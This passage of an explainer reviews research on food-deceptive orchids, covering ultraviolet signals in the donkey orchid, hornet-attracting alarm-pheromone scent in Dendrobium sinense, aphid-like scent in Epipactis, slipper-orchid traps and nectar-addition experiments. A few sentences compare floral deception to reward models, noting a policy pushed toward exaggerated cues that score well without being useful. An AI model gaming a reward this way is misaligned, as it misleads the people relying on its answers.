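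The hexagon is also only approximate. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues report that it did not accurately predict honeybees' sensitivity to different wavelengths, and that models based on measurements from bees did better. They add that the distance between two colours on such a map indicates how likely a bee is to tell them apart, which may differ from how alike they look to it. According to *Australian native flower colours*, nobody has measured the receptors of native Australian bees, so researchers use typical values for bees and their relatives.

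### Blocking the ultraviolet

The orchid's outer petals reflect between 18% and 37% of ultraviolet light, more than any other part of the flower. Their ultraviolet contrast with leaves is 0.34, compared with 0.27 for the pea's standard petal. To test whether bees respond to the reflected ultraviolet, Scaccabarozzi and colleagues sprayed the petals with a sunscreen that blocks ultraviolet and lets other light through. Control plants got the same spray at the base of the flower, where it would not change the display. In separate choice tests, the spray neither attracted nor repelled bees.

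The first experiment, in 2019, used 400 orchids in five populations. Half grew inside a patch of peas 30 metres square and half outside it, up to 10 metres from the edge. The team sprayed the plants around midday and counted the pollen packets that disappeared over the next two hours. The filter made no difference inside the patch, but outside it, bees took significantly fewer packets from orchids without an ultraviolet signal.

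In 2020 the team looked more closely at distance from the peas. They paired clumps of orchids that stood equally far from the nearest pea, from 0 to 15 metres away, and removed flowers so that both clumps had the same number. They then put the filter on the petals of one clump in each pair.

| Clumps | Flowers | Pollen packets removed | Per 100 flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural ultraviolet | 238 | 43 | 18 |
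| Ultraviolet blocked | 238 | 17 | 7 |

With the filter, removal was highest close to the peas and fell steadily with distance. Without it, removal peaked about 8 metres from the nearest pea. The filter made no detectable difference within a few metres of the peas, and the signal had no effect beyond 15 metres.

The overall effect is large, but the position of the peak depends on a curve fitted to 43 packets spread over 15 metres. The published sample sizes also don't quite agree. The methods describe 63 pairs of clumps with at least two plants in each clump, which would require at least 252 orchids, but the results list only 195.

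Both experiments counted pollen removed, but removed pollen may never reach another flower. *Evidence of introduced honeybees (Apis mellifera) as pollen wasters in orchid pollination* examines this problem in donkey orchids. Honeybees carry off the pollen packets, but *Does Climate Change Pose a Threat to the Guild Mimicry System* notes that only *Trichocolletes* has been seen to deposit them on another flower. Some of the 43 packets may therefore have been taken by bees that did not pollinate the orchid and were perhaps not looking for pea flowers.

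### Why eight metres

Scaccabarozzi and colleagues explain the peak by how long a bee can remember an exact colour. Bees compare colours precisely when they see both at once. Once the first is out of view, the precise memory fades in less than a second. A bee can fly about 7 metres in that time:

7 metres per second × 1 second = 7 metres

A bee that leaves a pea and meets an orchid 8 metres away has to rely on a vaguer memory of what the pea looked like. In The Conversation, members of the team compare this to buying paint for a repair, when people take a sample to the shop because they can't trust their memory of the colour. Orchids further away than that lose the benefit of growing near plants that attract bees.

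This is a reasonable guess, but the team made it after seeing the peak. It also assumes that the bee flies at top speed, whereas a bee moving between flowers at 3 metres per second would reach the limit of its memory after 3 metres. The colour-memory experiments were on honeybees and humans, and *Trichocolletes* may differ from both. Scaccabarozzi and colleagues expect the best distance to change with the spacing of the peas, so trials in denser and sparser patches could help test this guess. If memory and flight speed alone set the lower limit, that limit should be the same in both kinds of patch.

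Competition is a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Bees have little reason to try an orchid next to a bush full of nectar, whatever the orchid's petals reflect. If they take few pollen packets from any orchid there, a difference between sprayed and unsprayed plants would be hard to detect. But competition cannot explain why the filter mattered further away, because the clumps in each pair were equally far from the peas.

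The title of the 2023 paper mentions luring bees "from afar", but the eight metres is the distance from the orchid to the pea. Nobody measured how far away a bee was when it first responded to the orchid. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues note that honeybees detect small or distant objects with the green receptor alone, and so without colour. The filter left the petals' green excitation at 0.70, so a bee could presumably still spot a sprayed orchid from the same distance. The ultraviolet may have mattered only when the bee was closer and deciding whether to land.

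### A copy or an exaggeration

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version of a signal that an animal responds to more strongly than the natural one. The textbook example is a bird that tries to sit on an artificial egg much larger than its own. Schiestl describes two ways in which floral mimicry can evolve. Pollinators may favour flowers that closely match the plant they mimic, or they may favour an exaggerated signal at whatever strength attracts them most. The difference also matters for the comparison with reward models, because a policy pushed to produce extreme cues is no longer copying the answers that people liked.

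Sexual deception is a clearer case. Schiestl (2004), in *Floral evolution and pollinator mate choice in a sexually deceptive orchid*, found that *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* flowers make on average ten times as much pheromone as a female wasp, and that males prefer the larger dose. Zimmer (2004), in *Orchid Hacks*, suggests that females make less because predators and parasites can track them by the scent, a danger the flower does not face.

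The donkey orchid's outer petals are physically exaggerated: they are larger than any part of the pea flower and reflect more ultraviolet. The difference in green-receptor contrast is greater still, at 0.20 for the orchid and 0.05 for the pea's standard. Scaccabarozzi and colleagues propose that the extra ultraviolet works through peak shift. An animal that has learned to choose one signal and avoid another often responds most strongly to a signal that differs from the avoided one slightly more than the chosen one does. A bee that has learned to tell peas from duller surroundings might therefore prefer a flower that reflects a little more ultraviolet than a pea.

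The filter experiments cannot show this, because they removed nearly all the ultraviolet contrast, reducing it from 0.34 to 0.02. Nobody tested the pea's level, 0.27. The filter also increased the distance between the orchid's petal and the pea's on the hexagon map, from 0.17 to about 0.47 units. Sprayed orchids therefore lost their resemblance to the pea along with any exaggeration, and either loss could have deterred the bees.

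A weaker filter could help test whether the orchid benefits from copying the peas' ultraviolet signal or from exaggerating it. Researchers could lower the petals' ultraviolet contrast to 0.27 and place these orchids 8 metres from the peas, beside untreated orchids. If the orchid works as a copy, the dimmed flowers should lose at least as many pollen packets as the natural ones. If exaggeration helps, the natural flowers should still lose more. Horth, Campbell and Bray (2014), in *Wild bees preferentially visit Rudbeckia flower heads with exaggerated ultraviolet absorbing floral guides*, strengthened a signal and found that bees favoured the exaggerated version, though that signal was a dark area that absorbs ultraviolet.

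A preference for the brighter orchid could come from peak shift or from a sensory bias. Peak shift depends on experience, so a *Trichocolletes* bee that had never fed from a pea should not show it. If such bees still preferred strong ultraviolet, the orchid would be exploiting a sensory bias, and perhaps the peas would be too. The orchid would also have to attract more visits than the pea to count as a supernormal stimulus in the full sense. It got a weaker response than the pea in the 2018 observations, but those orchids stood within 2 metres of the peas, where the later experiments found no benefit from ultraviolet.

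Deceptive orchids do not seem to exaggerate their signals as a general rule. Coimbra and colleagues compared 95 tropical species, 19 of them known to be food-deceptive. The deceptive species tended towards ultraviolet colours that few other flowers have, but their signals were mostly no stronger than those of orchids that feed their visitors. Only their green-receptor contrast was higher, and their displays were smaller.

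## Orchids that smell like insects in distress

While the elder-flowered orchid and the donkey orchid attract bees looking for nectar, two other orchids attract insects looking for prey. *Dendrobium sinense*, from the Chinese island of Hainan, has a scent that partly matches a honeybee's, and hornets pounce on it. *Epipactis veratrifolia*, which grows from North Africa to the Himalayas, smells like aphids, and hoverflies lay eggs on it. Both scents include compounds found in alarm pheromones, which insects release when attacked. These chemicals warn others of the same species, but predators can also use them to find prey.

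### Hornets that attack a flower

*Dendrobium sinense* has white flowers with a red centre and no nectar. Nobody knew what pollinated it until Brodmann, Twele and colleagues studied eight populations in a forest reserve on Hainan for *Orchid Mimics Honey Bee Alarm Pheromone in Order to Attract Hornets* (2009). In 121 hours they counted 35 visiting insects, 30 of which were the hornet *Vespa bicolor*. The hornets pounced on the red centre, as they do on prey, and usually touched it for less than a second, whereas most pollinators settle on the flower.

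Hornets picked up or delivered pollen packets in only 5 of the 30 visits. But when the team watched three nests for half an hour, 30 of the 277 hornets going in or out were carrying packets. These almost certainly came from *Dendrobium sinense*, because the researchers never saw hornets remove pollen from the two other orchids in bloom. About 13% of 703 flowers set fruit, which is below average even for orchids that offer no food.

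Hornets feed their larvae mainly on insects, and they often catch honeybees at the hive or on flowers. Brodmann and colleagues also knew that another orchid, *Epipactis helleborine*, attracts caterpillar-hunting wasps by giving off the smell of leaves damaged by insects. They suspected that *Dendrobium sinense* smelled of the hornets' prey.

### What a hornet's antenna detects

A flower's scent is a mixture of compounds, and an insect may be unable to smell many of them. Recordings from its antenna can show which ones it detects. The team soaked fresh flowers in a solvent for 24 hours and put a tiny amount of the liquid through a gas chromatograph, a long heated tube that compounds travel through at different speeds, so they come out at different times. Part of the stream leaving the tube went to an instrument that registered each compound, and the rest blew over a hornet's antenna mounted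 between two electrodes. When cells in the antenna respond to a compound, the voltage between the electrodes changes. The researchers then identified the compounds with a mass spectrometer.

The hornets' antennae responded to five compounds. Two of these, benzyl acetate and benzyl alcohol, are among the most common ingredients of floral scent. The other three are heavier alcohols, which the team also found on the bodies of Asian honeybees, *Apis cerana*. One of the three, (Z)-11-eicosen-1-ol (eicosenol), is a major component of the alarm pheromone of both Asian and Western honeybees. Nobody had reported it in a flower before.

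| Compound | Micrograms per flower | Micrograms per bee sample |
|---|---|---|
| Octadecan-1-ol | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Eicosan-1-ol | 22.2 | 0.2 |
| Eicosenol | 10.7 | 17.3 |

The orchid and the bee contain fairly similar amounts of two of these compounds, but the flower contains about a hundred times as much eicosan-1-ol as the bee. The experiments did not test whether this excess makes the flower more attractive, as the donkey orchid's extra ultraviolet might.

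These amounts are also what a solvent extracts from a flower in a day, which may differ from what reaches a passing hornet through the air. Eicosenol evaporates slowly, and Brodmann and colleagues think this is why the antennae responded less to it than to the two common floral compounds.

### Dummy bees and a forked tube

A response in the antenna shows that a hornet can smell a compound, but the hornet may still ignore it. To see how hornets behave, the team washed dead honeybees in solvent until they had no odour, then put flower extract on some of these dummies and plain solvent on others. One hornet at a time spent ten minutes in a small cage with either a dummy or a real flower, and the team counted its approaches. They used six hornets for each test.

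The hornets approached the flower 7.7 times on average and the dummy with flower extract 6.5 times. They approached both significantly more often than the dummy with plain solvent. The hornets also pounced on the scented dummies, so the scent can provoke an attack without the flower's shape or colour.

Brodmann and colleagues concluded that the extract contained the most important compounds because it drew about as many approaches as the flower. The sample is too small to support this. Approaches to the flower varied so much between hornets (a standard deviation of nearly 10) that a test with six animals could easily have missed a real difference. Each dummy also carried the scent of five flowers, while the hornets in the other group met only one flower.

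The second set of experiments used a Y-tube, a forked tube with a different smell in each arm. A hornet starts in the stem, walks to the fork and chooses an arm. The team covered the tube so that the hornets could not see out, and swapped the two arms after every run. Each test used twenty hornets, one per run.

| Smell offered against a blank | p |
|---|---|
| Orchid flower | 0.001 |
| Flower extract | 0.02 |
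| Synthetic mixture of the five compounds | 0.01 |
| Eicosenol alone | 0.05 |

Here p is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the hornets chose at random. With 20 hornets, a split of 15 to 5 gives p = 0.04 and 14 to 6 gives p = 0.12. The evidence that eicosenol alone attracts hornets therefore depends on the choices of one or two hornets. The evidence for the whole mixture is stronger, and hornets showed no preference between the mixture and the flower's scent.

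Testing the mixture without eicosenol would have shown whether hornets need that bee compound to prefer the scent to the blank. Mochizuki (2025), in *Olfactory floral mimicry of injured ants*, ran this kind of test on *Vincetoxicum nakaianum*, a Japanese plant in the dogbane family pollinated by small flies that feed on the body fluids of injured insects. Mochizuki made a synthetic scent from five of the flower's compounds and left them out one at a time. Traps caught significantly fewer flies when either of two compounds was missing. Those two attracted flies when combined, but neither did alone.

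Mochizuki also tested the supposed model, an ant under attack. In a Y-shaped maze, 15 of 20 flies chose ants that a spider had killed. Only 5 of 10 chose crushed ants, perhaps because crushed ants gave off formic acid. Brodmann and colleagues did not test their hornets with an attacked bee. Ten years later, Wang and Tan wrote in *Honey Bee Alarm Pheromone Mediates Communication in Plant–Pollinator–Predator Interactions* (2019) that it was still unclear how hornets use the bees' alarm pheromone when they hunt at a hive.

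### The smell of alarm or the smell of bees

Eicosenol does not necessarily mean that a bee is in danger. Asian honeybees may also use it to mark food for other foragers, and Western honeybees carry small amounts on their bodies. The European beewolf, a wasp that hunts Western honeybees, needs those traces to recognise its prey. Hornets might use eicosenol in the same way, in which case the orchid would smell to them like bees in general. The orchid's five active compounds do not include isopentyl acetate, the main component of the sting alarm pheromone in all honeybee species.

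A later discovery strengthens the case that the orchid's scent mimics an alarm signal. Wen, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Foragers of sympatric Asian honey bee species intercept competitor signals*, put Asian honeybees in small vials, prodded them with a needle and analysed what they released. The alarm pheromone was rich in benzyl acetate, one of the two compounds in the orchid that had looked like ordinary floral scent. Earlier chemists had probably missed it because their equipment could not separate it from another component. The bees' antennae responded to benzyl acetate at a thousandth of the amount needed for isopentyl acetate. Less benzyl acetate than a single bee produces drove foragers away from a feeder full of sugar water.

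Wen and colleagues call this the first identification of benzyl acetate in the Asian honeybee. Brodmann and colleagues had already written that all five of the orchid's compounds occur in this bee's sting, but one of the two papers they cite for this is about the Western honeybee.

Wang and Tan note that hornets' antennae responded more strongly to benzyl acetate and benzyl alcohol than to the three heavier alcohols, and that both compounds are now known to occur in the Asian honeybee's alarm pheromone. The amounts of benzyl acetate in a bee and a flower are also similar. Wen and colleagues treat 10 micrograms as the output of 2.8 bees, or about 3.6 micrograms per bee, and an orchid flower holds 2.8 micrograms. The two teams used different extraction methods, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

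Benzyl acetate is so common in flowers that finding it in one more proves little. It also does not always alarm bees. Wang and Tan describe a winter-flowering plant, *Pachysandra axillaris*, whose scent is 95% benzyl acetate and which Asian honeybees prefer to other plants in bloom at that season. If the compound repels bees only in some settings, its effect on hornets cannot be inferred from its effect on bees. None of the Y-tube tests offered hornets benzyl acetate alone.

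The experiments also do not show whether the hornets' response is inborn. The team caught workers near three wild nests in August and September, when they could already have hunted many bees. A hornet that seizes a bee presumably smells the alarm pheromone just as it gets food, so it would have a good chance to learn the connection. Testing hornets raised without contact with bees or orchids could settle the question. Repeated tests with the same hornets could show whether they learn to leave the orchid alone, as bees learn to avoid empty flowers.

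### Hoverflies that lay eggs on an orchid

Adult hoverflies drink nectar, but the larvae of many species eat aphids, so the females look for aphids and lay their eggs nearby. *The Pollination Ecology of Epipactis consimilis Don (Orchidaceae) in Israel* (Ivri and Dafni, 1977) reports eight species of hoverfly pollinating the orchid now called *Epipactis veratrifolia*. Ivri and Dafni suggested that the flower copies the shape and colour of aphids. The small black swellings on its lip could pass for them.

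Stökl, Brodmann and colleagues (2011), in *Smells like aphids*, found that the flower also produces alpha-pinene, beta-pinene, beta-myrcene and beta-phellandrene. Several aphid species, including *Megoura viciae*, release a very similar mixture when alarmed. The flower's compounds attracted female hoverflies and induced them to lay eggs.

The orchid's scent does not match the common aphid alarm pheromone, (E)-beta-farnesene, which Verheggen, Arnaud and colleagues tested on one of the orchid's pollinators in *Aphid and plant volatiles induce oviposition in an aphidophagous hoverfly*. The scent is not a close copy of the *Megoura viciae* pheromone either, because the amounts and composition differ, according to the Max Planck Society's *Orchid tricks hoverflies* (2010), a statement about the research by Stökl and colleagues. The females' eggs are better evidence than the chemistry that they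 take the flower for a place with aphids.

According to the same statement, the flower contains a little nectar, which both male and female hoverflies drink. But the larvae hatch on a flower with no aphids and almost certainly die.

### Real aphids in the Himalayas

In the eastern Himalayas, some of these orchids do have aphids. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of floral deception in Epipactis veratrifolia (Orchidaceae)*, studied ten populations along the Salween River. They found no nectar, even under a microscope, yet fruit set was 45%, compared with 15.5% in Israel. The team searched the flower stalks for aphids and hoverfly eggs twice in 2012.

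| Flower stalks | With aphids | Aphids per infested stalk | With hoverfly eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In bud, March | 10.8% | 8.9 | 0.7% |
| In flower, March | 9.7% | 19.9 | 45.3% |
| In flower, April | 8.9% | 2.2 | 65.3% |

The share of stalks with aphids barely changed, but eggs were rare on buds and common once the flowers opened. Most females were therefore laying on stalks without aphids. In April the team counted 1,190 eggs on 632 stalks. If 8.9% of those stalks had 2.2 aphids each, there were about 125 aphids to feed the larvae from all those eggs.

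Jin and colleagues did see a few larvae eating aphids, and seven had reached the third stage, the last before they turn into pupae. The pupae dropped to the ground and the team could not recover them, so it is unknown whether any became adults. Newly hatched larvae cannot crawl far, and most of those on open flowers probably starved.

The Himalayan flowers also smell different. They produce both pinenes, but the rest of their scent is mostly limonene and eucalyptol, and the analysis found no beta-myrcene or beta-phellandrene. Aphids collected from the orchids' stalks had the same compounds on their bodies as the flowers, though in different proportions. This is weak evidence of mimicry, because the aphids could have picked up the compounds from the plant.

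A small field test did support a role for the pinenes. The researchers placed bottles of a synthetic pinene mixture beside some aphid-free orchids in bud and bottles of plain solvent beside others. Hoverflies approached the pinene-scented buds eight times and touched them three times, but approached the others once and never touched them. The test lasted 20 minutes and recorded no egg-laying, so it supports only the claim that pinenes attract hoverflies.

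### What the scent may have done first

In the Max Planck Society's statement, Bill Hansson, one of the researchers on the 2011 study, suggests that the scent began as a way to repel aphids. Aphids release pinenes when in danger, so other aphids avoid the smell. A plant that produced pinenes would have suffered less damage, and once hoverflies began to mistake the smell for aphids, it would have gained pollinators as well. Hansson notes in support that the orchid is remarkably free of aphids.

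The Himalayan plants make this explanation less convincing, because about a tenth of their flower stalks had aphids, and some were on open flowers. The aphid species there, *Aulacorthum solani*, may tolerate the smell. Researchers could test this by offering aphids a choice between stalks with and without added pinenes.

Jin and colleagues propose that the deception began instead as indirect defence, in which a plant attracts the enemies of the insects that eat it. On this account, the orchid's ancestors had aphids, and hoverflies came to lay eggs among them. The larvae ate the aphids and the adults carried pollen, so both sides gained. If the flowers later attracted hoverflies without supplying enough aphids, the partnership would have become deception with the same pollinator. The Himalayan orchids, with their few aphids and many eggs, would be an intermediate stage.

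The main evidence for this is a family tree of 20 *Epipactis* species that Jin and colleagues built from DNA. They added what was known about each species' pollinators and concluded that hoverflies probably pollinated the earliest members of the genus. But the tree cannot show that those early orchids had aphids on them or smelled like aphids. So far, researchers have found live aphids involved in pollination only in the Himalayan populations of *Epipactis veratrifolia*.

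The two proposals disagree about whether the plant first drove aphids away or fed them to hoverflies, but in both, the scent or the relationship with the insects had another purpose before deception. The hoverflies' response probably also predates the deception. A female that ignored the smell of alarmed aphids would avoid the orchid but might also miss real aphids. This fits what Schiestl and Johnson call receiver bias. *Dendrobium sinense* may have exploited a similar bias in hornets, though the wild-caught workers could have learned their response.

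### Food for larvae

*Dendrobium sinense* advertises food and provides none, although the food it advertises is prey for the hornets' larvae. *Epipactis veratrifolia* is a borderline case of food deception. A female hoverfly uses the smell of aphids to find where her larvae can eat, so the flower imitates an egg-laying site as well as food. The adults also get a little nectar in the Mediterranean region, and a few larvae get aphids in the Himalayas.

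*Epipactis veratrifolia* deceives females looking for aphids even when it gives them nectar, because its scent advertises aphids. *Pollinator and floral odor specificity among four synchronopatric species of Ceropegia* likewise classes some flowers of this African and Asian genus as deceptive because they smell of other food, even though they contain traces of nectar. The live aphids are a stronger objection to calling the orchid deceptive, since they are what the scent advertises. A female on an infested stalk may find some of the food she is looking for, though probably not enough.

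Whether an insect wants food for itself or for its young also affects what it can learn. *The betrayed thief* describes the plant *Aristolochia rotunda*, which smells of freshly killed insects and attracts flies looking for a meal. These flies can discover at once that there is nothing to eat. A hoverfly seeking food for her young has usually left by the time her eggs hatch, so she doesn't find out that her larvae starved. If she drinks nectar while there, she may have a reason to return. A fixed reward model likewise gets no feedback on whether the answers it scores were useful.

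Mistakes that hoverflies cannot learn from could still affect their evolution. Females that lay on orchids lose offspring, so natural selection should favour those that can tell the flower from a colony of aphids. The pressure may be weak if most females lay most of their eggs near real aphids. According to the Max Planck Society's statement, the orchid also reduces the number of hoverflies available to pollinate it by causing larvae to starve, and Hansson says the team has no coherent explanation for this. Part of the explanation may be that each plant gains immediately from a visit, while all the orchids in the area share the later loss of pollinators.

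## Slipper orchids, their scent and their lack of nectar

Slipper orchids trap their visitors, unlike the orchids described so far, which let them leave at once. The lip, the lowest petal, forms a pouch like the toe of a slipper, and an insect that falls in has to crawl past the stigma and the pollen to get out. The best-known slipper orchids belong to *Cypripedium*, which grows mostly in northern temperate regions, and *Paphiopedilum*, from tropical Asia. *Calceolaria*, a mostly South American genus also called slipper flower, has a similar pouch but is not an orchid, and most of its species give bees an oil to feed their larvae.

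### How the trap works

Slipper orchids have two anthers, one on each side of the column, while most orchids have only one. A sterile third stamen forms a shield in front, over the opening of the pouch. Insects often land on the shield or on the rim and slip. In *Phragmipedium vittatum*, a South American slipper orchid, downward-pointing cells and a coating of mucilage make the surface slippery.

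An insect in the pouch can't easily go back the way it came, because the walls are smooth and the rim curls inwards. It can climb the back, where hairs give it a foothold, to reach two small exits, one beside each anther. On the way it passes under the stigma, which picks up any pollen the insect has brought from another flower. Then it squeezes past an anther and leaves with new pollen on its body.

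An insect passes the stigma before the anther, so a single trip through a flower rarely pollinates it with its own pollen. But if the insect then enters a second flower on the same plant, it can deliver the plant's own pollen. The trap works only for insects of the right size, since a large bee can't get through the exits and a very small one may pass without touching the stigma or anther.

An insect that falls in has to take this route whether or not it finds food, so the flower's colour and scent only have to get it to land.

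### The scent of the lady's slipper

The Eurasian lady's slipper, *Cypripedium calceolus*, has a yellow pouch three to four centimetres long and smells of apple or apricot. Its main pollinators are small solitary bees that feed at other plants nearby. Etl and colleagues examined whether the orchid smells like those plants. On the shore of the Königssee, a mountain lake in Bavaria, they listed the food-giving plants that grew within ten metres of flowering orchids and attracted the same kinds of insects. They found eight such species, two of which had no detectable scent.

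To collect scent, the researchers put an oven bag over a flower or flower head and pumped the air through a small absorbent tube, usually for half an hour. They separated and identified the compounds with a gas chromatograph and a mass spectrometer. For the orchid, they used samples that colleagues had taken from 14 plants in 2014. They sampled three to seven plants of each neighbouring species, mostly in 2023.

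The orchid produced 67 compounds, more than the 58 from all six scented neighbours together. It shared at least one with each of them.

| Neighbour | Compounds in its scent | Shared with the orchid |
|---|---|---|
| *Hieracium bifidum*, a hawkweed | 14 | 7 |
| *Hippocrepis comosa*, horseshoe vetch | 23 | 6 |
| *Primula farinosa*, bird's-eye primrose | 9 | 6 |
| *Dryas octopetala*, mountain avens | 11 | 2 |
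| *Leontodon incanus*, a hawkbit | 2 | 2 |
| *Globularia cordifolia*, a globe daisy | 3 | 1 |

The neighbours had much less in common with each other than with the orchid. Only three compounds occurred in more than one neighbour, and 11 of the 15 pairs of neighbours shared none. The orchid shared an average of 4 compounds with each neighbour, while pairs of neighbours shared an average of 0.33.

The length of the orchid's list could account for most of this difference, because Etl and colleagues compared raw counts. Suppose that every species drew its compounds at random from one common pool. The number that two species share would then be proportional to the product of their list lengths. That product averages about 692 for the orchid and a neighbour, and about 97 for two neighbours:

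692 / 97 ≈ 7

So the orchid would share about seven times as many compounds with a neighbour as two neighbours share with each other, even if it imitated none of them. The rest of the twelvefold difference depends on just five matches among the neighbours. The orchid's list of compounds may also be longer partly because it comes from more plants. Many of its compounds made up less than half a percent of the scent, and small samples can miss such traces.

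Releasing many compounds could still help the orchid, because a passing bee is then more likely to have met one of them on a flower with food. The calculation only weakens the case that the orchid copies these particular neighbours.

The orchid's scent does not resemble any neighbour's in its proportions. It consists mainly of octyl acetate (32%), which no neighbour produces, and linalool (30%), which makes up only 1% of the scent of horseshoe vetch. The primrose's main compound makes up 60% of the primrose's scent but 2% of the orchid's.

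This looks more like generalised food deception than mimicry of one plant. The orchid also produces eight of the twelve compounds that occur in more than half of seed-plant families, so part of its scent would be familiar to insects almost anywhere. Etl and colleagues think it combines these general signals with imitation of particular neighbours and of bee pheromones. As evidence of local imitation, they note that *p*-cresol and indole, which the orchid shares with its Bavarian neighbours, are missing from its scent south of the Alps and in Scandinavia. Sampling the neighbours there would show whether they also lack the two compounds.

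The evidence for pheromone mimicry is weaker. Octyl acetate and several related compounds occur in the pheromones of *Andrena* bees, some of which pollinate the orchid. But at the Königssee most pollinators are *Lasioglossum* bees, which are not known to use these compounds.

Etl and colleagues did not test how insects respond to the scent. In an earlier study, the antennae of the orchid's pollinators had responded to eight of the shared compounds, but nobody had tested which of these attract the insects. Experiments with scented artificial flowers could test whether the shared compounds attract bees, and whether a mixture of many attracts them better than a few.

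### Hoverflies and a yellow shield

Coimbra and colleagues describe food deception as generally visual, without scent cues. The Eurasian lady's slipper is hard to reconcile with that description, but *Paphiopedilum barbigerum*, from south-west China and northern Vietnam, fits it well. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2009), in *Pollination by deceit in Paphiopedilum barbigerum (Orchidaceae)*, found no scent compounds in its flowers. Its pollinators, female hoverflies of two species, land on a slippery wart in the middle of the flower's shiny yellow shield and fall backwards into the pouch.

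The shield strongly reflects light with wavelengths of 500 to 560 nanometres. Most pollen-eating hoverflies have an innate preference for this yellow, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the orchid exploits that preference. The lack of scent supports the idea that the flower lures flies by sight, but a match between its colour and a known preference is indirect evidence. Painting the shield another colour and counting the flies that still land would be a more direct test.

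*Learning to be unfaithful* (2026) reports that flower preferences weaken with experience in another hoverfly species, *Eristalis tenax*. It compared reared and wild-caught flies on yellow and white artificial flowers of two sizes. If the preferences of the orchid's pollinators also weaken with experience, the yellow shield should work best on flies that have visited few flowers.

*The functional significance of complex floral colour pattern in a food-deceptive orchid* reports an experiment on colour in a related orchid, *Paphiopedilum micranthum*, which is visited by bumblebees. The flower's centre contrasts with its outer parts. When researchers simplified this pattern, the flowers exported and received pollen less successfully. This supports a role for colour patterns in attracting bees, but it doesn't test whether yellow attracts hoverflies.

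Food may also be a less effective lure for hoverflies than a place to lay eggs. *Paphiopedilum dianthum* attracts egg-laying females of one of the same two species, and 58.5% of its flowers set fruit, compared with 26.3% in *P. barbigerum*. Shi and colleagues suggest that egg-laying flies pay more attention to the flowers and return more often. This is plausible because a female that leaves before her eggs hatch can't learn from what happens to them, but the two orchids also differ in other ways.

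### Two explanations for the missing nectar

If nectar brings more visits, plants that make it should leave more offspring, and nectar should spread through the population. The necessary mutations seem to occur, since *Effect of nectar supplementation on male and female components of pollination success* points to family trees in which deceptive orchids have evolved food many times. Something must therefore favour the plants that make no nectar.

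Jersáková and colleagues discuss two main explanations for the lack of nectar. One is that a plant without nectar saves energy, which it can put into flowers and seeds. The other is that having no nectar promotes cross-pollination, because an insect that soon leaves an empty plant is more likely to take the pollen to a different one.

The comparison with AI training depends on which explanation is right. If training favours superficial features because they are easier to produce, as Wang, Tian and colleagues argue, a plant that saves energy by not making nectar would be a fair parallel. The cross-pollination explanation has no such parallel, because the orchid benefits when a bee finds nothing and leaves, while an answer does not score higher for being useless.

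*Microbial diversity in the floral nectar of seven Epipactis (Orchidaceae) species* reports estimates that plants use 3% to 30% of their energy to make nectar. Jersáková and colleagues doubt that the small amount an orchid would need makes much difference to it. Tuomi and colleagues add that saving this energy is most useful to plants that lack the resources to make seeds, whereas many deceptive orchids receive too little pollen. Spare sugar can't produce seeds in a flower that no insect has pollinated. It might help the plant survive and flower again, which matters for a perennial, but that benefit would take years to measure.

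### Adding nectar to a lady's slipper

The cross-pollination explanation is easier to test, because researchers can put nectar into the flowers and see where the pollen goes. In *When it pays to cheat*, Walsh and Michaels (2017) did this with the small white lady's slipper, *Cypripedium candidum*, on a prairie in Ohio. Like all *Cypripedium* species, it has no nectar. Each stem usually carries one flower, but a plant can have several stems. Its pollinators are bees four to six millimetres long that normally carry one pollen packet at a time.

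The experiment used 100 plants in 25 groups of four. In each group, the researchers put two microlitres of sugar solution in the pouch of every flower on two randomly chosen plants, and replaced it every two days. The other two plants received none. The researchers also stained the pollen of each plant in a group a different colour, so they could tell whether a pollen packet on a stigma came from the same plant or another one. The groups were 20 metres apart, much further than these bees seemed to carry pollen.

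| Result | No nectar | Nectar added |
|---|---|---|
| Pollen packets removed | 52 | 51 |
| Share of received packets that came from the same plant | 26% | 78% |
| Share of removed packets that ended up on the same plant | 17% | 52% |

Nectar didn't change how many pollen packets the bees removed or how many the plants received, but it tripled the share of received packets that came from the same plant. This is probably because bees that found sugar went into more flowers on the same plant, or into the same flower again, though Walsh and Michaels didn't time the visits.

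Self-pollination was costly. A fruit from another plant's pollen contained 0.033 grams of seed on average, and a fruit from the plant's own pollen 0.016 grams. If every pollinated flower produced a fruit, the expected weight of seed per pollinated flower would be:

without nectar: 0.74 × 0.033 + 0.26 × 0.016 ≈ 0.029 grams

with nectar: 0.22 × 0.033 + 0.78 × 0.016 ≈ 0.020 grams

A plant with nectar would need about 45% more pollinated flowers to make up the difference. Only 48% of the pollen packets removed from plants with nectar avoided the plant's own stigmas, compared with 83% without nectar, so a plant with nectar would also need about 70% more packets removed to send as much pollen away from the plant.

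Weight may understate the damage from self-fertilisation. *Mating System and Fine-Scale Spatial Genetic Structure of the Tropical Epiphytic Orchid* (2026) reports that 14 of 24 seed capsules from wild *Rhynchostylis gigantea* produced no seedlings, and suggests that self-fertilised embryos often die early. In Ohio, plants with nectar also aborted more fruits, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

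The number of fruits did not differ significantly between the two treatments. Walsh and Michaels say in their abstract that the plants without nectar did slightly better, but in their discussion they say the plants with nectar did.

There is little direct evidence about pollen that reached other plants. The team searched for stained pollen packets within ten metres and found only eight of the 103 removed packets on other plants. All eight came from plants without nectar, as the cross-pollination explanation predicts. The packets had travelled 40 centimetres on average and 76 at most. The team didn't add plain water to the plants without nectar, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of sugar from that of repeatedly handling the flowers.

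### What other nectar experiments found

Several teams have added nectar to orchids that lack it and watched how pollinators respond. *Lack of floral nectar reduces self-pollination in a fly-pollinated orchid* (Jersáková and Johnson, 2006) reports that flies visited 2.6 times as many flowers on *Disa pulchra* when the flowers contained sugar solution. *Pollen carryover, geitonogamy, and the evolution of deceptive pollination systems in orchids* (Johnson and Nilsson, 1999) reports that bumblebee queens visited more flowers and stayed longer on two European orchids when nectar was added. One of the two was *Anacamptis morio*, then called *Orchis morio*. Walsh and Michaels cite a later experiment on the same species, which estimated that 39.5% of removed pollen would land on the plant's own stigmas with nectar and 8.6% without.

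These results agree that nectar keeps insects on the plant and increases self-pollination. The experiments disagree about whether it increases pollination overall.

| Orchid | Pollen removed after adding nectar | Flowers that received pollen |
|---|---|---|
| *Cypripedium candidum* | No change | No change |
| *Disa pulchra* | More | More |
| *Dactylorhiza sambucina* | More in one of three groups | More |
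| *Orchis mascula* | More in some populations | More in some populations |
| *Anacamptis morio* | More or no change | More or no change |
| *Barlia robertiana* | Less | No change |

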